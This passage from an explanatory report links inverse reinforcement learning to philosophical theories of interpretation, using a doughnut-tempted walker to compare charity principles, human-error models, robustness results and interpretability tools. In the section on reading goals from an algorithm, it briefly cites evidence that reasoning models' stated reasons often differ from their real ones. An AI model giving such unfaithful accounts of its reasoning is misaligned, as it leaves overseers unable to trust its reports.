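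Indeterminacy is the loosest match. An equivalence class contains the reward functions that fit a policy, and someone can accept this mathematical result while believing that the walker really has just one of them. The size of the class also depends on what we assume about the planner. It is fairly small if we know that the walker is Boltzmann-rational, but it contains every reward function if we know nothing. McGregor and colleagues draw a similar contrast between the classical representation theorems, where fairly simple transformations connect the descriptions that fit, and their own framework, where the permitted attributions can be "of very different character".

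### Where the match breaks down

McGregor and colleagues point out that most inverse reinforcement learning programs take the environment as known, leaving only the goal to infer. Davidson's interpreter has to infer beliefs as well. We can put the belief that the café is closed into the planner, but this groups it with temptation and habit, even though a helper could correct the belief with one sentence.

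Interpreters also differ in the evidence they have. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour, from Lewis's, who has every physical fact about the person being interpreted, including facts about the brain. But Davidson's behavioural evidence includes people's attitudes to sentences. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program usually has a list of situations and actions, and it treats any speech in that list as further actions.

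The programmer also decides what counts as the same situation. *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation* (Flaten, 2020) illustrates Davidson's worry about how options are worded with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about 600 people in danger. In one version, programme A saves 200 of them, and programme B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the other, 400 people die under A, while B has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The outcomes are identical, but most people choose A in the first version and B in the second.

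A programmer who records the two versions as the same choice has to count one of these answers as a mistake. Including the wording in the state allows a reward function that makes both answers optimal. Choosing the states therefore already involves judging which differences a sensible person could care about.

The assumptions differ most deeply in their purpose. Davidson offered charity as a condition of having beliefs and desires at all, so a creature that violated it completely would have no goals. A prior is a guess about a fact, and it could be wrong about the next person. Lewis's view falls in between. Elliott explains that Lewis defines mental states by the roles they typically play, so a few individuals may have states that rarely play those roles. On this view, humans in general must be roughly rational, but for any one human, rationality works more like a prior.

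### Five readings and four principles

In the temptation reading, café lunch is again worth 10, a doughnut 6 and no lunch 0. The test compares this reading with the three degenerate decompositions and with a fourth rival, the same reading with both parts reversed. Davidson and Lewis died before Armstrong and Mindermann published these decompositions, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not cite Davidson, Lewis or Dennett. None of these writers drew the verdicts below, which are this report's inferences from the principles.

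If charity means maximizing rationality, we choose the reading on which the walker falls least short of the walker's own goals. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, gives a simple version of this theory, in which the correct attribution is "the most rationalizing assignment given her perceptual evidence and dispositions to act". We can measure the shortfall as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. On the temptation reading, the walker gets 6, where the best possible outcome was 10 and the worst was 0, a loss of 40 per cent. On the reversed reading, the walker gets −6, where the best was 0 and the worst was −10, a loss of 60 per cent.

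| Reading | Maximal rationality | Humanity | Eligibility | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Survives: nothing is at stake, so no choice is a mistake | Fails: people with ordinary lives care about food, comfort and company | Fails: there are limits on which basic desires a person can lack | Fits, but the planner simply is the policy, so the goal adds nothing |
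| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | Survives: every action earns the maximum | Fails: no ordinary history gives someone this goal | Fails: the goal is a list of movements with nothing else in common | Fits, but we need the whole policy before we can state the goal |
| Anti-greedy planner, penalty for following the policy | Fails: the walker loses 100 per cent at every step | Fails: nobody gets everything wrong | Fails: the goal is to depart from the same list of movements | Fits, but again we need the whole policy first |
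| Temptation, both parts reversed | Fails: the walker loses 60 per cent at the corner | Fails: someone who wanted to go hungry could simply not eat | Doubtful: "no lunch" is a simple idea but a strange thing to want for its own sake | Survives: a short description predicts a great deal |
| Temptation | Fails: the walker loses 40 per cent at the corner | Survives: people often give in to food within reach | Survives: wanting lunch is ordinary | Survives: a short description predicts a great deal |

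### Why maximal rationality removes the mistakes

Maximal rationality excludes the anti-greedy reading, as we would hope, but it also excludes the temptation reading and keeps two of the degenerate ones. If we always prefer the interpretation with the smallest loss, we will end up with one on which everything the walker did was wanted, or on which nothing mattered, and a helper will have no mistakes to correct.

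An interpreter can reach the greedy reading by a series of reasonable-looking steps. If we say the walker prefers doughnuts, the café booking the evening before looks like a mistake. We can remove the apparent mistake by saying the walker values "a café booking, in the evening" and "a doughnut, at midday". If the walker buys no doughnut on rainy days, we add the weather. Each step makes the walker look more rational and the reward function longer, until every situation has its own entry and the reward function is a copy of the policy.

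Davidson and Lewis would not accept maximal rationality as a statement of their view. Davidson made room for weakness of will, and Lewis wrote, in a passage that Elliott quotes, that folk psychology credits us with only "a modicum of rationality". But relaxing the standard doesn't solve the problem. If we accept any reading with a loss below 50 per cent, the temptation reading passes and its reverse fails, but the greedy and indifferent readings still pass. Their loss is zero, so any upper limit that admits the temptation reading also admits them.

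Charity is nevertheless good evidence against the anti-greedy reading. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers notes that we can easily imagine people with no morals, and almost as easily people who never learn from experience, but that it is much harder to imagine someone who systematically acts against their own goals. He concludes that matching means to ends matters more to our idea of an agent than good values or good learning do. The greedy walker matches means to ends perfectly, so we need some other reason to reject the greedy reading.

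### What humanity and eligibility add

Under the principle of humanity, we can attribute mistakes to the walker if they are mistakes that people make. We can read the walker as giving in to a doughnut within arm's reach, but not as looking for food every day while trying to avoid it. The walker's history also matters to the interpretation, as with the misleading notice on the café door.

Its weakness is still that it uses the interpreter as the model for the person being interpreted. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence will each find a different interpretation of the same person the most charitable. Self-knowledge is not entirely stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which small differences, such as the order of the questions, changed what people said about their own values.

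The principle of humanity also depends on our identifying our own goals correctly. Lewis wanted to interpret humans in general before interpreting Karl, which would stop us from reversing Karl's goals alone. But we could still reverse everyone's goals and planners at once, and this interpretation would predict the same human behaviour. We reject it because we are confident that we ourselves want to eat when we are hungry, but a program has no such starting point.

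Eligibility excludes the greedy reading for a different reason. A long list of unconnected movements is a poor candidate for something to want. This assumes a ranking of possible goals, and Lewis said little about where that ranking comes from. The details of that ranking matter for the reversed reading, because "lunch" and "no lunch" come out about equal if we rank goals only by how natural their contents are. We also need a limit on what people can want for its own sake, loose enough to allow for someone who is fasting. The reversed reading gives the walker both an unusual goal and a daily failure to achieve it when achieving it would be easy, and that combination counts against it.

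Williams, whose bubble example extended Lewis's argument, appeals to good values and good learning as well as consistency, and takes for granted what perceptions and actions are about. Chalmers thinks perception alone could provide most of the constraint on interpretation. For example, if seeing fixes what we mean by "one metre apart", we can have definite thoughts about objects 200 metres away, beyond anything we can see, which removes much of the bubble problem. This doesn't help with the walker, because settling what the walker's thoughts are about still leaves open how much the walker wants a doughnut.

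Together, the principles of humanity and eligibility rule out the bizarre readings of the walker's behavior. This is progress, because the theorem alone permits every reward function. But preference, temptation, mistaken belief and habit are all human, and all involve things that people want, so the principles don't settle which of them explains the behavior, and we still don't know which kind of help the walker needs.

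### Predictive success

Dennett's standard distinguishes readings that make the policy's behavior easier to predict from readings that only restate the policy. If we say that the walker wants lunch but can't resist nearby food, we can predict what will happen on a new street with a bakery. The greedy reading, like the lectern's supposed wish to stay put, doesn't help us predict anything until we are told what the walker would do there.

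Prediction can't separate the temptation reading from its reverse, however, because reversing both the walker's desires and how the walker acts on them leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. Dennett's full method would reject the reversed reading before making any predictions, when we ask what desires the walker ought to have. Like the principle of humanity, that step relies on our knowledge of human needs rather than on predictive accuracy.

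### Combining the principles

No column of the table gives a satisfactory answer alone, so we might try to combine them. Elliott describes Anandi Hattiangadi's version of Lewis's theory, in which three voters, Ms Charity, Ms Rationalisation and Ms Naturalness, each rank the possible interpretations. In a seminar abstract from Stockholm University, Hattiangadi argues that each of the usual principles alone produces ties between the intended interpretation and bizarre ones. Another abstract, from the Swedish Collegium for Advanced Study, argues that combining the principles does not help.

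That argument uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. When there are at least three options, no method of combining several rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that the combined ranking of two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two, and another is that no single voter should always get their way. Hattiangadi considers several ways around the theorem and concludes that none makes sense for interpretation.

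Elliott replies that Lewis's principles describe parts of a single theory of how people work, so they are not independent voters. There is also some reason to doubt that all of Arrow's conditions matter here. Letting one citizen decide every election would be unfair, but principles have no interests, so we can apply one first and use the others only to choose among the readings that remain.

The result then depends on the order in which we apply the principles and on how much rationality we require. If we start by requiring maximal rationality, only the indifferent and greedy readings remain, and the later principles can't restore the temptation reading. If we start by requiring only near-enough rationality and then apply the principle of humanity, the temptation reading remains, along with the other ordinary readings of the walker. The second procedure is much closer to what people do, but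 nothing in the table justifies it. We prefer it because we already believe that people have ordinary goals and sometimes fail to achieve them.

### Is there a fact to find?

A helper who can't decide whether preference or temptation explains a policy might give each explanation a probability. Whether that makes sense depends on whether there is a fact about which is right. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett were not writing for such a helper, so the implications below are inferences from their views.

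Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume realism, the view that there is a fact about what a person believes and wants. Lewis was also a realist. He thought desires are inner states that cause behaviour and, according to Elliott, rejected the idea that they are merely dispositions to behave in certain ways. On this view, a probability of 0.6 for temptation is like a doctor's probability for a diagnosis. It may be well or badly judged, and evidence from inside the walker's head could change it even if more behavioural evidence could not.

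Davidson thought we may say, "if we please", that there is no fact about which of several acceptable interpretations is right, just as there is no fact about which temperature scale is right. Giving two of them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would then be like saying there is a 60 per cent chance that the temperature is really 20 degrees Celsius and a 40 per cent chance that it is really 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. Probabilities would still make sense if we were unsure which group of equivalent interpretations fits the walker. Preference and temptation may well belong to different groups, since they call for different help.

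Dennett holds that two rival patterns can both be real and can lead to different predictions. It makes sense to give each prediction a probability, because we can check it against what happens. It makes much less sense to give one to the claim that the noon choice was a mistake if both readings predict everything the walker will ever do, because nothing could show that the probability was too high or too low. The helper could still weight the readings 0.6 and 0.4, but these weights would express how much the helper cares about serving each pattern. McGregor and colleagues, whose work follows Dennett, regard the variety of permissible attributions as a strength of their approach.

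The difference affects whether more research is worth paying for. Suppose a helper can make a café booking that the walker can't cancel. If the walker is tempted, the booking replaces a doughnut worth 6 with a lunch worth 10, a gain of 4. If the walker prefers doughnuts, the booking causes a loss of 4. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the booking has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, so the helper should make it.

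Suppose a brain scan could reveal which reading is true. The helper would then make the booking only if the walker was tempted, for an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. A realist should therefore value the scan at 1.6. If there is no fact for it to reveal, the scan is worth nothing, even if the helper uses the same weights and makes the same booking.

A realist can also allow that some people have no settled goal. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept that if a person's attitudes are indeterminate, the true interpretation will reflect this. A helper could therefore assign a probability of 0.3 to temptation, 0.2 to preference and 0.5 to there being no fact about which it is. The scan would then be worth up to 0.8, half as much as before, if the helper would still make the booking after finding no settled goal. But if there is no settled goal, the true value of the booking would be neither a gain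 of 4 nor a loss of 4, so the helper would need some other reason to make it.

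## Models of human error and the cost of getting them wrong

The principles of interpretation leave preference, temptation, mistaken belief and habit as possible explanations of the walker's doughnut. Programmers who need an answer usually specify a model of how people fall short of their goals and estimate its details from data. Most choose noisy rationality, which allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

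### A mistake repeated every day

Suppose the walker would rather have lunch at the café but gives in to a doughnut on 20 of 25 working days. A Boltzmann-rational model with β at 1 explains this by making the doughnut worth ln(20/5), or about 1.4, more than the lunch. If the lunch were worth 1.4 more instead, the model would predict a doughnut on only one day in five. Each doughnut therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by four, and each café lunch divides them by four. After 25 days, the odds are 4¹⁵, or about a billion to one, in favour of the wrong explanation. Another month of the same behaviour would raise those odds further.

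### Inferring goals and failings together

Evans and colleagues, who invented the doughnut example, added two systematic errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, to the noise. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. The discounted value rises steeply as the reward gets close, so someone who sets out for one reward can come to prefer another on the way.

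Suppose a doughnut is worth 6, lunch at the café is worth 10, and k is 1. The walker starts 12 steps from the café. One doughnut shop is on the route, 9 steps away, and another branch is 8 steps away in a different direction. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 10/13, or 0.77, and the nearer doughnut 6/9, or 0.67, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the shop on the route, the doughnut has a value of 6 and the café, 3 steps away, has a value of 10/4, or 2.5, so the walker goes in. An ordinary discount factor could not produce this change of mind, because each step towards the two places would raise both values in the same proportion.

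Evans and colleagues call an agent Naive if it doesn't foresee the change, and Sophisticated if it does. A Sophisticated walker might take a longer route that avoids the shop. If there is no such route, the walker might go straight to the nearer branch, or might correctly predict that the café is attractive enough for the walker to resist the doughnut.

The program then applies Bayes' rule to everything it doesn't know about the person:

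P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Here θ contains the person's values, beliefs, impatience, level of noise and type (Naive, Sophisticated or not a hyperbolic discounter). In our example, if the walker is Naive, k is 1 and there is no noise, the café must be worth more than 6 × 13/9 (about 8.7), or the walker would have gone to the nearer branch. It must be worth less than 24, or the walker would have resisted. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a similar result for Alice's trip. Either her choices were very noisy, or she was Naive and liked the café more than doughnuts, but not by too much.

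The program can also consider several failings at once. Another agent, Beth, takes a long detour to the café. She may be avoiding the doughnuts or, if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have been hoping for noodles. In the program's model, the more strongly Beth expected the noodle shop to be open, the more her path suggests that she likes noodles.

The researchers compared these inferences with people's. People who knew that Alice was well informed and liked the café attributed her doughnut to temptation, and those who knew the same about Beth thought she took her detour to avoid temptation. Without this background, people and the program agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each trip.

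In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent go to a doughnut shop twice and make the detour to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought so, with a margin of error of plus or minus 7 points. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The result is good evidence that people don't simply count visits, but weak evidence that they inferred a preference for the café, since they may have been evenly divided.

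The program can detect temptation because its designers included it among the possible failings. They also treated the undiscounted values as the person's real preferences and impatience as the error. Someone who thought the walker's real preferences were the ones felt at the shop door could run the same calculation and count the doughnut as a success. The program never infers that a person's preferences are the reverse of what their choices suggest, because it assumes that nobody chooses worse than at random.

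Steinhardt and Evans use an example about procrastination to show how much it matters which errors a model allows for. Alice has nine days to write a paper, and doing the work lowers her utility by 1 on whichever day she does it. A fully rational agent would write the paper on the first day or never. A hyperbolic discounter may put it off, because with the discount parameter k set to 1, the loss seems to be only 0.5 if she leaves the work until tomorrow. Alice waits until the last possible day. After six days, a model that allows only for noise gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the paper, but this probability never becomes high in a model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting.

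### Learning the failings from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. A program that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. The researchers jokingly suggest that it might then delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

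They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network to imitate a person's planning, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its policy matches the person's. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they could not adjust both freely and expect the right answer, so they assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar environments and tested two further assumptions:

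- **Some goals are known.** The network learns how the person plans from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. Training then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour.

The test used simulated agents instead of people. They moved through mazes of 14 by 14 squares, and seven squares in each maze had rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, and the others were Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version. Each method's score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the goals the method inferred.

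| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from known goals | 89.5% |
| Start near optimal, then learn planner and goals together | 86.4% |
| Assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Learn planner and goals together from scratch | 2.6% |

All five methods used the neural network, which plans only approximately, and this reduced the reward they recovered. With an optimal agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Their detailed results are more mixed. The exact planner ignored biases, yet it recovered over 96 per cent from four of the five biased agents without noise. It did much worse with noisy agents,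 recovering only 8.7 per cent from the one that was noisy but unbiased, and it averaged 71.9 per cent across all the agents.

The mazes may also have made biases look less harmful than they are. A program could do well by finding the best square and staying there, and a biased agent that eventually reached that square would show which one it was. The walker who never gets past the doughnut shop doesn't reveal the goal in this way.

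The method in the last row of the table, which learned everything from scratch, was best at predicting behaviour. The researchers moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the agents' next moves. For an optimal agent, this method predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the one that started near optimal. It had learned a decomposition that predicted behaviour accurately but contained an almost useless reward function, as we would expect from Christiano's argument about mimicry.

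### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much we could learn from a biased person if we knew the bias exactly. They used simulated people because checking the answer with real people would require already knowing their goals. Changing one part of a rational planner's calculation produces a particular bias. For example, raising the probability it assigns to good outcomes makes it optimistic, and stopping the calculation after a few steps makes it short-sighted.

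The researchers tested these planners in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, every bias had some strength at which it made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, except for a distorted sense of gains and losses based on prospect theory.

Their driving example shows why this can happen. A driver who plans well merges between two cars whether or not they care about speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges normally. The experiment used four possible reward functions and measured the average negative log probability the program gave the true one. A program that learned nothing would score ln 4, or 1.386. The score was 1.383 for a driver who planned seven steps ahead and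 0.690 for one who planned three, which correspond roughly to giving the true reward a probability of a quarter and a half.

Likewise, a patient walker who reaches the café shows only that lunch there is worth more than a doughnut, whereas the tempted walker in our example shows that it is worth between 8.7 and 24, if we know that k is 1.

Wrongly assuming that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational could produce worse inferences than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. In one maze, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the two rewards were worth about the same, so the program wrongly assigns them similar values.

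The model did not have to be exact, however. In many cases, a program that was given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Confusing one kind of short-sightedness with another was also much less harmful than ignoring it. If the program assumes the walker's k is 0.1 when it is really 1, it infers that the café is worth between 7.3 and 7.8, which is too low but still more than the doughnut's 6.

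These are early results from small simulations, and Chan and colleagues said that the field still needed studies of real people. Skalse and Abate have since worked out which wrong models still lead to the right goals, but standard practice has changed less. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still describe IRL and its counterpart in economics as assuming that people maximise expected reward.

### Which mistakes a model can survive

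A program can use the wrong model of a person and still infer the right goal. Skalse and Abate define when this is guaranteed. Let f(R) be the policy that the program's model predicts for a person whose true reward function is R, and let g(R) be the policy that the person actually follows. The program looks for a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to the error if, for every R, every such R′ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g can, and that if f were correct, any reward function the program inferred would be equivalent to R.

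Two reward functions can be called equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows what each of the usual models tolerates under these two standards.

| Program's model | To find the best policies, the person must | To rank all policies, the person must |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | be Boltzmann-rational, perhaps with a different β |
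| Maximum causal entropy | act like a maximum-entropy agent whose goal has the same best policies | be a maximum-entropy agent, perhaps with a different α |
| Optimal | fit the model exactly | the model generally cannot do this, even when it is correct |

The first condition is fairly permissive, because any pattern of mistakes is harmless if the best action remains the most common one in every situation. A Boltzmann-rational model still ranks the café above the doughnuts if the walker gives in to the doughnuts on two days out of five, but not if the walker gives in on four.

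Identifying the best option is less useful when that option is unavailable. Suppose the walker can also have soup at home, and values the café at 10, soup at 8 and a doughnut at 6. The walker chooses the café 50 per cent of the time, a doughnut 30 per cent and soup 20 per cent. The program correctly ranks the café first but ranks the doughnut second. When the café closes for a holiday, a helper that uses this ranking will recommend the doughnut instead of soup.

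Skalse and Abate prove that all three models also lose the guarantee if the program is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor or about how the environment works. On a scale where a reward function and its opposite are 1 apart, there is then no guaranteed limit below 0.5 on how far the inferred reward is from the true one.

For example, suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 goes to a café and stays there, but the program assumes a factor of 0.905. It could explain this behaviour with a reward of −90.5 for arriving, 10 for each further hour and 100 for leaving. At 0.905, going and staying is worth −90.5 + 0.905 × 10/0.095, or about 4.8, so the person should go. At the true factor of 0.9, it is worth −90.5 + 0.9 × 10/0.1 = −0.5, so a helper using these rewards would keep the person at home.

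A similar problem arises if the bus to the café comes half the time but the program estimates that it comes 60 per cent of the time. The program could assign −20 to catching the bus and +30 to missing it, since these average zero at its estimate. At the true rate they average +5 per attempt, so a helper would send the person home from the café to wait for another bus.

No sensible programmer would find these rewards plausible, and restricting the possible rewards can remove such cases. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, the program can't reward the person for missing the bus. If only one transition has any reward, the program can't offset a penalty for arriving with a bonus for leaving. Skalse and Abate point out that these restrictions help only if the person's true goal satisfies them. The restrictions may also leave other errors that the model can't tolerate.

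Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the preference we infer. If a walker chooses the café 50.1 per cent of the time and we measure 49.9 per cent, we conclude that they prefer the alternative. Someone so nearly indifferent loses little from this mistake. But requiring every reward function to be of a certain size doesn't restore the guarantee, because potential shaping can add large rewards that cancel out over time, making the reward function large even when the real preference is small.

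### Missing facts, plans and options

An error model can describe a person's reasoning correctly and still fail because the program doesn't know the person's situation. Steinhardt and Evans note that people forget things, sometimes only a short string of characters. If someone forgot their password and opened a new account, a program that assumed perfect memory might infer that they had stopped liking the old one.

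Long plans also make goals hard to infer. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which they enjoy the task predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the plan could reach 100 per cent, but a small error in the details could bring it below 99. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong goal. An assistant relying on that model would have no reason to mention a shortcut that let the person skip the task.

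Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to hope that a program which understood the plan would also predict the details of the work better, but they use an example from language modelling to warn that it may not. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time models that ignored this structure and predicted each word from the few before it were more accurate than models that used it.

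The available records make this worse. Many internet services have short records of a large number of people, and even a long record of one person covers only what they did online. It might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed. Rohin Shah, introducing the essay, observed that having the person's entire policy would remove worries about short records. The smaller worry about forgotten passwords would remain, because the policy would still need interpreting.

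A program can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the walker has only enough money for a doughnut, buying one doesn't show whether they prefer the café. A program that assumes they could have afforded either will count every such purchase as evidence that they prefer doughnuts. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who found that such errors can be catastrophic in some cases and not in others.

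### Keeping every goal that fits

Some recent research avoids choosing a single reward function or a detailed model of error. It keeps the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the behaviour and a few stated assumptions. Earlier versions needed at least one optimal demonstrator, meaning someone who performs the task perfectly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this with a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. For demonstrator k, a reward function r stays in the set if

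best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ.

The program needs each limit εₖ as input. It keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities, so each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The demonstrators must share a goal, and the limits must be loose enough not to exclude it.

We could apply this to the walker by treating the evening self and the lunchtime self as two demonstrators. Let the café be worth c and the doughnut 1 − c. The evening self books the café. If we assume this choice is at most 0.1 worse than the best one, then (1 − c) − c ≤ 0.1, so c is at least 0.45. The lunchtime self buys a doughnut. If we assume this choice is at most 0.3 worse than the best one, then c − (1 − c) ≤ 0.3, so c is at most 0.65. The feasible set runs from 0.45 to 0.65, so either meal could be better. If we trust the evening choice completely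 and set its limit to 0, the café is at least as good as the doughnut. If we set the lunchtime limit to 0 instead, the doughnut is at least as good. The limits now serve as the error model, and we can't infer them from the walker's behaviour.

The method works well when people's failings differ. In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew about only one. The error was how much lower the truly best route scored under the inferred rewards than the route those rewards favoured. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treated the common detours as things people wanted.

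They found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to judge arithmetic answers. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five tools and made dummy calls to the others. With all five demonstrators, the trained model preferred the fully correct answer to a nearly correct one about 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

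Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. The feasible set also always contains a reward function that gives everything the same reward. To avoid choosing it, they pick the reward function under which the demonstrators do best compared with a policy they assume is much worse. This method could still mistake a shared failing for a goal. If every demonstrator stops for doughnuts and the comparison policy wanders at random, rewarding doughnut eating will make the demonstrators look better by comparison.

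According to Kim and colleagues, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) select a reward from the centre of the feasible set instead. In the walker's case, the midpoint is 0.55, which slightly favours the café, but only because of the limits we chose.

### How complete does an error model have to be?

Christiano objected that a complete model of human error would be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate largely agree. They say that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and related fields, and that no realistic model will be entirely free of error.

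But a helper doesn't need a complete account to make a particular decision. To choose between the café and the doughnut shop, it only needs to know which is better, which is the same for both values of k. It would need to know more if getting to the café required a detour worth −2 to the walker. The detour would be worthwhile if k is 1, because lunch is then worth at least 2.7 more than a doughnut, but not if k is 0.1, because lunch is then worth at most 1.8 more.

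The results for Boltzmann-rational models also show which errors we can leave out. If we only want to find the best option, we can ignore any failing that still leaves it the most common choice. We have to model failings that regularly change the most common choice, because otherwise the program will treat them as goals. A program that only recommends lunch may have to account for little besides temptation and opening hours. One that manages someone's career, health and savings will have to account for many more failings of this kind, so the objection becomes stronger as we use a system for more tasks.

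It is also hard to tell when the list of failings is long enough, since better predictions don't show that a program has found the right goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker called Bob who would carry on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or think he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking would correctly predict his behavior in a wide range of situations. Even without a complete model of Bob, we can still doubt the theory because of what we know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans think this kind of knowledge is hard to turn into a formal assumption that a program could use.

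## Evidence from speech, inner workings and other people's judgement

We know about addiction partly from studying brains, partly from what smokers say, and partly from a shared sense of what people want. All three might also help us work out the walker's goals.

### Reading goals from an algorithm

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers adds computational facts as a third starting point, alongside Davidson's behavioural evidence and Lewis's physical evidence. In computational interpretation, we know a system's algorithm, its computational states and the relevant facts about its surroundings, and we have to work out its propositional attitudes, such as believing that the café is open or wanting lunch. Lewis said that interpreting Karl from complete physical knowledge was not a "real-life task", since nobody knows that much about a brain. Chalmers thinks the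 task is more realistic for an AI system, because we can know nearly all the computational facts about it.

Chalmers sets researchers the goal of producing a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. In a log for the walker, an entry for "the café is closed" would support the mistaken-belief reading, while the absence of any thought of food before the turn would support habit.

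To write the log, we need rules for inferring attitudes from computational states. Chalmers describes two kinds. Under information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with, as some neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do. For example, a system wants an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Nobody has a complete theory of either kind.

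The use principle excludes the reversed walker, but only because it includes a normative assumption much like Russell's minimal rationality. It doesn't help with temptation, because the walker acts in the evening to bring about a café lunch and at midday to bring about a doughnut, and so counts as wanting both.

Goals are particularly hard to study with current methods for analyzing neural networks. A probe is a small program trained to detect a fact from a network's activity. Researchers built probes that detected which squares held black tiles from the activity of an Othello-playing network, which was possible because they knew where the tiles were. To build a probe for goals in the same way, we would need examples in which we already knew the system's goal.

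Another method, the sparse auto-encoder, splits a network's activity into millions of features without such examples. Many features correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But an active "doughnut" feature would not show whether the walker wanted a doughnut, expected one or was trying to avoid one. Models that reason in words before answering themselves produce something like a thought log, but Chalmers cites evidence that the reasons they give are often not the real ones.

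### Why did Alice call?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which two algorithms lead to the same act for opposite reasons. Alice is playing against Bob. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands, instead of folding and letting him take the pot.

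Alice may want money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand, the reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| How she estimates her chance of winning | from the cards | from Bob's behaviour |
| Her rule | call if the chance is above 0.5 | call if the chance is below 0.5 |
| Her estimate in this hand | 989/990, or 0.999 | 0.2, say |
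| What she does | calls | calls |

Alice's hand beats 989 of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, which gives the first estimate if all pairs are equally likely. The second Alice takes Bob's confidence to mean that she will lose. A helper who knew the odds should advise the second Alice to fold but leave the first alone.

If we could read Alice's program, we would see how it makes its estimate and whether it calls above or below 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that we could infer her goal from this only if the variables mean what their names suggest. In the second program, the estimate is named "P_win". If it is Alice's chance of winning, she calls when she expects to lose. If it is Bob's chance, she calls when she expects him to lose, and is trying to win his money. We can't tell which it is from the name, because changing the name wouldn't affect what the program does.

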